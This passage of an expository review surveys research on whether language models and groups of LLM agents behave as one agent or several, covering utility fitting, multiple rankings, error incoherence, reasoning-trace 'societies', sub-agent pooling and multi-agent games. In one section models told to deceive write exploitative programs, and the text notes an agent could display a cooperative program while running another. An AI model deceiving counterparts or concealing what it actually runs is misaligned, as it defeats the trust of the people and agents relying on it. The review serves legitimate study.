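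The two accounts differ about what would happen without the restriction. If successive selves disagree, she pays to remove the cake because she would otherwise eat it. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, she may pay even though she would have resisted. The bank's records wouldn't show whether someone who accepted a locked account would otherwise have spent the money. The grocery experiment comes closer to showing this kind of difference, because it recorded both what people did when they were free to change their orders and whether they wanted to give up that freedom. The two were barely related, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which people see their own conflicts clearly.

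Schelling claimed only that people act as if they had several selves, and such a theory can be useful if it predicts what people will do. Bundling is its best success so far, since Ainslie derived the effect from the shape of the discount curve before anyone had tested it in people or rats. But he derived it by adding up discounted rewards, and the total is the same whether the rewards go to one person or to a succession of selves. The theory needs bargaining between selves only to explain how a person keeps a rule that nobody enforces, and the direct evidence for that bargaining still comes only from experiments in which researchers made a suggestion to some students and smokers.

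## Experiments on single models: one set of goals or several

Unlike a person, a language model can face the same choice a thousand times without remembering the earlier trials, and anyone who has its parameters can alter its internal activity while it runs.

### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single utility function could explain a model's choices. They compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or someone receiving a kayak. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

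A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. If outcome x has mean μx and variance σx², the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) = 84%. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5. The model should then pick x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. The researchers fitted the curves to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

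The predictions were more accurate for more capable models (those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge), and preference cycles were rarer. If a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, three random outcomes would form a cycle 25% of the time, but for the largest models this happened less than 1% of the time. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

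Later work supports the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including religion and public policy, and utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the rest on average. But it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so utilities that predict a model's answers may not predict its actions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real tasks instead of stated preferences and again found that more capable models were more coherent. However, it cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

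A model's choices can fit one set of goals well at one moment and still change over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers much better than an exponential one. If GPT-4o acted on such a curve, it would reverse some of its choices as the rewards came closer, as people do in Ainslie's theory.

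### Wording and option order

One objection is that a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) notes that recent models can be very sensitive to the wording of instructions and the order of items. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which 43 models favoured the answer "A" even when researchers randomised the order of the options.

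Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affected the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long sections of software code. The fitted utilities hardly changed, so wording doesn't seem to be a serious problem for these two models.

The order of the options did matter when a model had no clear preference. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, and note that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. But averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of picking "A", so the improvement doesn't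 show that the letter expresses indifference. A user asks the question in only one order, so to predict the answer we need to know that order as well as the utilities.

Forcing a choice can also hide incomplete preferences. If we made the pizza committee pick between pepperoni and mushroom, it might choose each half the time, as an indifferent agent might. Only another test, such as the small bonus, would distinguish the committee from the indifferent agent. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but decisiveness under forced choice can't establish whether a model's preferences are complete.

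Numerical answers provide a stricter test of consistency. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, she should be willing to pay $6 to swap the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts like these and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. But the models were estimating what a person would pay, so their inconsistency may reflect poor estimates more than conflicting goals.

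### Several rankings inside one model

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose instead that a model may have several rankings, each internally consistent, and answer from different ones at different times. Suppose a model answered a third of the time from each of the rankings of P, Q and R, whose majority votes formed a cycle. It would then pick x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time, which one ranking with independent noise can't produce.

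Seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compared items in four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

If a model has one ranking, with the same kind of noise on every item, and usually picks x over y and y over z, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

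Preferences that break the rule can still be consistent with the fit used in *Utility Engineering*, because that fit allows some outcomes to have more noise than others. If we raise x's variance in the earlier example from 0.5 to 15.5, x beats z only 69% of the time, although y still beats z 84% of the time. But the fit can't produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS's, because under it the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

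Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, with some answers decided by a coin toss. It predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a single ranking did. The table shows the effective number of rankings for four of the AI models. This number is 2 when two rankings are used equally often and about 1.4 when the split is 90–10.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
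|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.6, but those answers came from many different people. The fit for OLMo on jokes was unreliable, and the method worked less well in tests on artificial data with five rankings than with four or fewer.

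The figures for city populations make it hard to interpret each ranking as a separate set of goals. It takes nearly five rankings to explain OLMo's answers, but the model presumably doesn't have five competing wishes about which city is largest. Its information may just be patchy, so that it relies on different clues at different times. The mixture also can't fully explain the broken rule, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking and the answers still broke the rule. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

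Their findings conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem. They used fairly small models, and small models were also less coherent in *Utility Engineering*. A single ranking can also predict more than 90% of a model's choices even when its errors follow a pattern.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Even a model with consistent preferences might act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by not consistently pursuing any. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

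error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

Suppose two models each write code that is scored on ten tests, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One model always passes the same nine tests and fails the tenth. The other fails each test one time in ten. Both pass 90% of the tests on average, but the first model's error-incoherence is 0 because its results never vary. The second model averages 0.9 on each test, so its bias² is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance makes up 0.09/0.10 of its error, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

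Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much more incoherent.

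The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

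Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 20 to 2 and variance from 20 to 8, total error falls from 40 to 10, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The tasks also had clear correct answers that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers trained a very capable model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would outweigh everything else.

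A language model with one set of goals can still make varied errors, because it usually picks each word partly at random and one unlucky early choice can send the rest of its reasoning in a different direction. Varied errors therefore aren't in themselves evidence of competing sub-agents. Livnat and Pippenger's work suggests that internal conflict can also produce perfectly regular behaviour.

Competing sub-agents should make a model's answers vary together. Suppose a model answers yes to each of two questions in half of its runs. If one sub-agent would answer yes to both and another no to both, and they take turns controlling whole runs, the two answers will always match, whereas answers that vary independently would match only half the time. Neither Hägele's split of the error nor Chawla's mixture can show this pattern, because the first doesn't measure links between answers and the second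 treats each comparison as an independent draw. A researcher could test for it by asking many related questions within each run.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging four attempts cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Averaging is much harder with actions, since an agent that has deleted a file often can't go back and try again.

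### Simulated perspectives in reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long "trace" of intermediate steps before they answer, and these traces sometimes read like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same base models. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four kinds of conversational behaviour in traces for 8,262 problems: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

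After adjustment for the problem and the length of the trace, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. Both models' traces also seemed to contain more varied personalities and kinds of expertise. In a trace about rewriting a sentence, for example, Gemini identified seven perspectives, including one that proposed new wordings and another that objected when they changed the meaning.

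To check Gemini's accuracy, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and in debates between two people it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker. These results show that Gemini can separate real speakers, but not that it can recognise one person arguing with herself, which is harder.

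Kim and colleagues also intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or suppressed it while the model played an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% over 1,024 problems and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8% and made the behaviours less common.

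So the conversational features probably contribute to the gain. But the intervention strengthened a marker of surprise, which isn't the same as adding a party with its own goal. It also made the model check its results far more often, and a single reasoner who says "wait" and looks again would benefit too. The researchers estimated that checking and similar habits accounted for only part of the gain, but that estimate relies on a statistical model and on Gemini's counts.

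Training experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the arithmetic game rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to produce self-questioning and conflicting perspectives. A model first trained on example dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 steps compared with 28%. The model without either kind of initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

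This may be best described as a search procedure written as a conversation, and it doesn't amount to bargaining. One reward went to the whole trace, so no perspective had its own reward to protect. The perspectives had different approaches to the puzzle, not different goals. Reconciliation also hardly increased during training, and Kim and colleagues say the approaches seemed to compete instead of combining. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that thinks by simulating a group. Researchers could test for bargaining by giving one perspective a different goal and seeing whether the others changed their terms in response.

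### Sub-agents as probability distributions

A network might also combine competing tendencies before it produces any text. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a theory of how this could work. They represent a sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next words, that gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the sub-agent favours. The sub-agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers usually train language models to maximise the log-probability of the training text.

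The whole network combines its sub-agents by weighted logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. The formula takes Harsanyi's weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities and turns it back into probabilities. It suits neural networks because most of them end by adding up scores and converting the totals into probabilities the same way.

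Suppose a model can answer a question, give a warning or tell a joke. Two sub-agents with equal weights both strongly favour answering, but one prefers warnings to jokes and the other prefers jokes to warnings.

| | Answer | Warning | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sub-agent** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Second sub-agent** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
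| **Simple average** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To get the logarithmic pool, we multiply the two probabilities for each outcome and take the square root, which gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04. These add up to 0.98, so we divide each by 0.98. The first sub-agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 if it acts alone to −0.360 under the pool, and by symmetry the second gains equally. Each sub-agent's second choice becomes less likely, but their shared favourite becomes more likely. Under the simple average, each would get only −0.417.

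Lee and colleagues prove that simple or weighted averaging, which is equivalent to picking a dictator at random, can never benefit every member. Pooling also can't benefit everyone when there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability lies between the members' own. If one member gives an outcome 90% and the other gives it 60%, the pool makes it less likely than the first member would. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but it doesn't always. If the sub-agents' distributions are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), each gets −0.943 alone and only −1.100 under the pool. For some groups, no choice of weights makes every member better off.

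This standard is demanding because each member compares the pool with having complete control, which they can't all have. If the two members in the last example would otherwise toss a coin for control, each would expect −1.151, so both would prefer the pool. Sub-agents could therefore have a reason to combine even when they lose by the theory's standard.

The theory also bears on reports from some users that training a model to be helpful makes it easier to draw out a hostile persona. Lee and colleagues call the helpful persona "Luigi" and its opposite "Waluigi". They prove that if Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, and no other component on Luigi's side loses weight, then some component opposed to Luigi must gain weight to offset the change. But the theorem guarantees a stronger Waluigi only if the permitted change in behaviour is small compared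 with the increase in Luigi's weight, and developers who train a model to be helpful normally want its behaviour to change.

They also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same small limit on how far the model may change. The result is approximate and holds for small changes, and it assumes developers can find the Waluigi direction and push against it.

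These results are all about probability distributions. Lee and colleagues call "persona" a heuristic name for a component in their mathematics, which needn't correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different sub-agents. So being able to describe a model's output as a compromise between two sub-agents is no evidence that the model contains two, just as Wentworth's committees can represent an agent that has no separate parts. Evidence would have to come from inside the network, for example from finding two components, strengthening one, and checking whether the output shifts as the pooling formula predicts.

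## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

A group of language-model agents clearly has several parts, whereas it is hard to tell whether a single network contains several sub-agents. An experimenter can give each agent its own instructions, control what it sees, change its payoffs or replace it with a different model, and run the same group hundreds of times.

### A guessing game without communication

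In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl asks when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In his guessing game, each of ten agents names a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size.

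Agents that all think alike do badly at this task. Suppose ten agents have a target of 253. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, too low. If they all then move to 26, the total is 260, too high, and they can go back and forth forever. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, such as three guessing 26 and seven staying at 25. In early trials with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent cut the group's odds of success by about 8%.

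Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To measure what a group carries beyond its members, Riedl uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells us about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. His main score is

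S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + I(X₂ now; V next) + …]

where V is the group's error, X₁ is the first agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and so on for the other agents. The score is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than all the individual guesses do when we add up what each one tells us separately.

For example, suppose two agents each choose high or low, and V is whether their choices match. If they match in one round, they always match in the next, but each agent's own choice is random. V then predicts its own future perfectly, which contributes 1 bit, and neither agent's choice alone predicts it at all, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same choice and never change it, and V is that choice. Each agent alone then predicts V perfectly, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The score is lower for groups whose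 members duplicate one another, and a pair in perfect agreement gets the lowest score.

The groups scored above zero on average with all three prompts, after corrections for small samples and for trends over time. This is evidence about the groups taken together, but only about 3.5% of them passed a 5% significance test individually. That is no more than we would expect by chance, so we can't use the score to tell whether a particular group is integrated.

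The prompts changed how the groups worked. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and those told to think about the other agents differed most. Some explained their guesses by citing their persona's experience, in one case with herding cattle. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing with the first two prompts, but they clearly predicted the error when agents were told to consider one another. Even then, the best pair among the three predicted it about as well as all three.

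However, the groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. Neither complementary nor duplicated information predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl estimates that the instruction to consider others raised success indirectly, by making the agents' contributions more complementary, but this estimate was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). He found broadly similar patterns with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3. Groups using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the others would do.

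### Why integration is not a shared goal

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both play at random, an observer must see both coins to know who won. The two moves together therefore carry information that neither carries alone, even though the players' goals are directly opposed.

Every prompt in Riedl's experiment gave the agents the same goal. The experiment therefore shows how agents with a common goal can come to play different parts in reaching it, but not how agents with different goals come to act as if they shared one. A further experiment could test this by giving each agent an extra reward for guessing low and checking whether the group still hit the target. Jørgensen and colleagues' test of collective agency requires changes of this kind. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property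 that also occurs in very simple systems.

### Two agents with opposed instructions

*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) describes an experiment in which two language models had opposed instructions on a simulated financial website. One was a chatbot that tried to get visitors to contact a financial adviser. The other played a visitor with one of six personas and had to resist as that persona realistically would. Neither model had access to the other's objective.

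According to Liss and colleagues, such agents drift into agreement whatever their starting positions, and the conversation ends in a state that satisfies neither side's objective. They attribute this to the lack of a reward function. A reinforcement-learning agent has an explicit quantity to maximise, whereas a language-model agent has only a prompt, so they think nothing corrects the conversation when it goes wrong.

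They don't measure this drift, but they cite earlier simulations by Chuang and colleagues as evidence and report that some of their own visitors agreed too readily during development. The visitors' behaviour was more varied in the control condition, where the chatbot had only its prompt to guide it. Three kinds of visitor contacted the adviser more than 90% of the time, and those playing someone in mourning did so 90.1% of the time. But the rate was only 0.6% for busy young "digital natives" and 1.0% for "fee hawks", who are sceptical about costs.

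These rates leave out visitors who agreed to the contact while their stated resistance stayed high, so a few of those counted as hold-outs may have agreed out of politeness. But in the example conversation, the fee hawk says he would rather do his own research, and his resistance rises from 0.18 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the session ends without a deal. The visitors' behavior seems to have depended mostly on the personas they were assigned.

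Liss and colleagues added a controller that chose the chatbot's sales pitch and also limited how much resistance the visitor could report. For example, if a visitor's resistance had been falling and now stood at 3 on a five-point scale, the visitor could not report a 4 on the next turn. Over about 60,000 simulations covering several versions of the controller and of the visitors' behaviour, the best version raised the contact rate from 46.1% to 78.1%. Success required low final resistance, so some of this gain may come directly from the limits. Real customers won't accept such limits, and Liss and colleagues stress that they tested no humans.

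The paper calls the result jointly optimal, but contact with an adviser was the chatbot's objective, and a visitor might well have preferred to read about pensions alone. The controller is therefore closer to domination than to bargaining. It also lowered the rate in one group, mourners, to 65.6% when it replaced the chatbot's more sympathetic manner with structured sales pitches.

Other experiments show that prompts can be enough to make agents hold their positions despite discussion. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents shared a fishery and discussed it after every catch. One set of groups had 20 GPT-4.1 agents each, including a few whose prompts made them competitive or concerned for the group. All of these groups kept the fishery going for the full six rounds. Despite having that much time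 to talk, the competitive agents took an average of 6.5 units a round and the group-minded ones 1.5. The fishery survived because the other agents took less than the competitive ones, even though the agents never came to share the same goals.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated games

Newer models also hold their positions when cooperating would lose them points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. Every possible combination of models, including copies of the same model, played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

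When the models played a game once, without any arrangements to encourage cooperation, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Earlier studies had attributed such selfishness to reasoning, but here models without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract can work much like the penalty Tanya and Cinque might have arranged before their arrest, except that the defector pays the other player. If a lone defector has to pay 2, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the partner does.

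Players can also let a mediator move for them, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never does worse than defecting, and if the other player also delegates, it gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which proposal to use.

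The table shows the average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the models that did best.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
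| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **New partners, with their past moves shown** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **The same, plus the past moves of earlier partners** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and a full enough record of past moves can all support complete cooperation between rational players. The theory also permits universal defection and doesn't explain why contracts worked so much better than reputations. One reason is that players have little left to work out once everyone has signed an enforced contract, whereas a player relying on reputations has to judge why a stranger defected in an earlier game. The models were less cooperative towards partners who had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no history.

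Some of the failures came from poor play. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", and it did worst of all the models with a mediator. Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts and lost out to models that occasionally defected. In the calculation behind the last column, cooperation rises largely because successful models spread and replace most players like these, without any model learning.

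A group with a good contract can therefore look from the outside like a single agent maximising the group's earnings. But the models mostly justified their choices by pointing to their own payoffs, so they would probably go back to defecting if the contract lapsed.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Conflict can begin before any agents meet, when their owners choose which to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that mediators should intervene at this stage. In one of their examples, two companies negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can use a strong but expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices. If each pursues its own interest, both use cheap models, the second company adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used strong models without the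 tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

A platform could ban the tool. Both companies would still use cheap models, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85. Although the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the second company would lose 0.05, so the ban isn't a Pareto improvement and that company has no reason to agree to it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also analyse existing data on 13 language models that bargained with one another by alternating offers. If each side picks the model that earns it the most, given the other side's choice, their combined payoff is about 0.073. Letting both sides choose only from most of Google's Gemini models would raise this payoff by about 11%. Recommending a pair of models, and giving each side a voucher if both follow the recommendation, would raise it by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about 10% of the original payoff.

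These gains are calculated from the payoffs of earlier games, and nobody has yet tested the vouchers with real owners. The calculation also shows that a mediator has to know a lot to choose which models to permit. If the platform left one older Gemini model on the permitted list, both sides might settle on it and end up worse off than with no restriction.

### Agents that write readable programs

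Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied the theory of program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another's code, to language models. They first checked that models could understand such code. Each model read 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

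The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game. Each player could read the other's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could inspect each other's code as they played. In each of ten runs, the players wrote ten programs. Some players were instructed only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

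The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much better than the players they faced. The players told not to deceive wrote many defences and were the most likely to copy their opponent's moves. So deception may not help much when agents can read one another's code.

This comparison shows the effect of the instructions. To measure what readable code adds, we would have to compare these players with others given the same instructions but unable to see each other's programs. The players also submitted the actual programs that would play for them, whereas a company's negotiating agent could show its counterpart a cooperative program and then run a different one, unless someone else could verify which one was running.

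### Sharing a fishery

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to study how language-model agents share a resource that can run out. In a typical version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. The group can catch at least 600 units over 12 months if each agent takes 10 a month, because the 50 left each time grow back to 100. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and the group's total catch is 100.

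Few of the models tested in 2024 could sustain the lake's fish stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises the cause as a failure to reason about the long-term effects of fishing. Larger commercial models did better, which might suggest that the problem would disappear as models improved.

The fishery still collapses in later versions of the game. When Faulkner and colleagues ran groups of eight GPT-4o agents without leaders, it lasted an average of 1.9 rounds out of six. With 20 GPT-4.1 agents and no leader, it collapsed in the first round every time. A more recent model can therefore still fail completely, but the results don't show that newer models are worse, because these versions are harder than the original. The groups are larger, and the fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3.

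Faulkner and colleagues tested whether leaders would help by running 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten for each combination of settings. Some groups had no leader, some had one permanent leader, and some elected one of four candidates before each round. The leader proposed a policy, saw how much everyone had really caught and reported on it to the group. On average, groups with elections caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long.

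The table shows results for eight GPT-4o agents whose instructions encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Rounds survived, out of six | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.9 | 118 |
| **Permanent, competitive** | 1.1 | 101 |
| **Permanent, self-interested** | 3.2 | 165 |
| **Permanent, altruistic** | 5.2 | 182 |
| **Permanent, group-minded** | 5.8 | 221 |
| **Elected** | 4.5 | 179 |

A permanent group-minded leader did best, so elections don't seem to be valuable in themselves. They help when nobody knows beforehand what kind of leader a candidate will be, because voters can replace a bad leader. In groups with one candidate of each kind, voters clearly favoured altruistic and group-minded candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

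The comparison with leaderless groups is less straightforward because adding a group-minded leader changes some members' goals as well as how the group makes decisions. Ordinary agents had neutral instructions, while a group-minded leader was told to care about the others. We could separate the two effects by giving one member of a leaderless group the same instructions as the leader but no title, policy or private report. The leaders also couldn't enforce their policies, since every agent still chose its own catch in private. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a simulation where one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool, which is closer to domination.

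Groups can also make enforceable rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The programs can fine members for overfishing, move fish between members or expel someone. The fishery supports all five agents comfortably in one setting and barely in another. In the harshest setting, fishing alone can't support all five.

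The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but then voted those laws down. A single agent acting for the group would presumably have adopted one. Longer reasoning and starting with a stock of fish in a common treasury both helped somewhat. The agents did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, while expressing ethical concerns about it, and the experimenters could make them more or less willing to do so.

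Punishment hasn't reliably solved the problem either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public-goods game in which they could join an institution whose members could pay to punish others. Reasoning models were more likely to stay out and live off others' contributions, which lowered both their own earnings and the group's. They behaved more like the selfish player in textbooks than like the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, who paid to punish people they would never meet again.

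### Failures and fair comparisons

Groups of agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with conflicting interests. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into three categories: poor system specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Even misaligned agents may want the same things. One agent may not pass on information that another needs, or may ignore what another has told it.

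In Riedl's groups, every agent had the same target, but many groups still went back and forth around it. In Liss and colleagues' simulations, some conversations stagnated because neither agent moved them forward, and some chatbots kept repeating one sales pitch whatever the visitor said. Most of these failures did not reflect a hidden conflict of goals.

A group may also not be worth the extra computing it uses. Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing as one, so we should compare them with one agent that gets the same total amount. Suppose a single agent solves a problem 30% of the time, and a team of five solves it 60% of the time. If the single agent gets five independent attempts and we can recognise a correct answer, at least one attempt will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If we can't recognise correct answers, or if the agent makes the same mistake each time, the extra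 attempts help much less.

Riedl doesn't claim that his groups did better than a single agent would have. A single agent can find any whole number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time. Dividing the task among ten agents that couldn't communicate made it much harder, but was useful for studying coordination.

### Three explanations of cooperation

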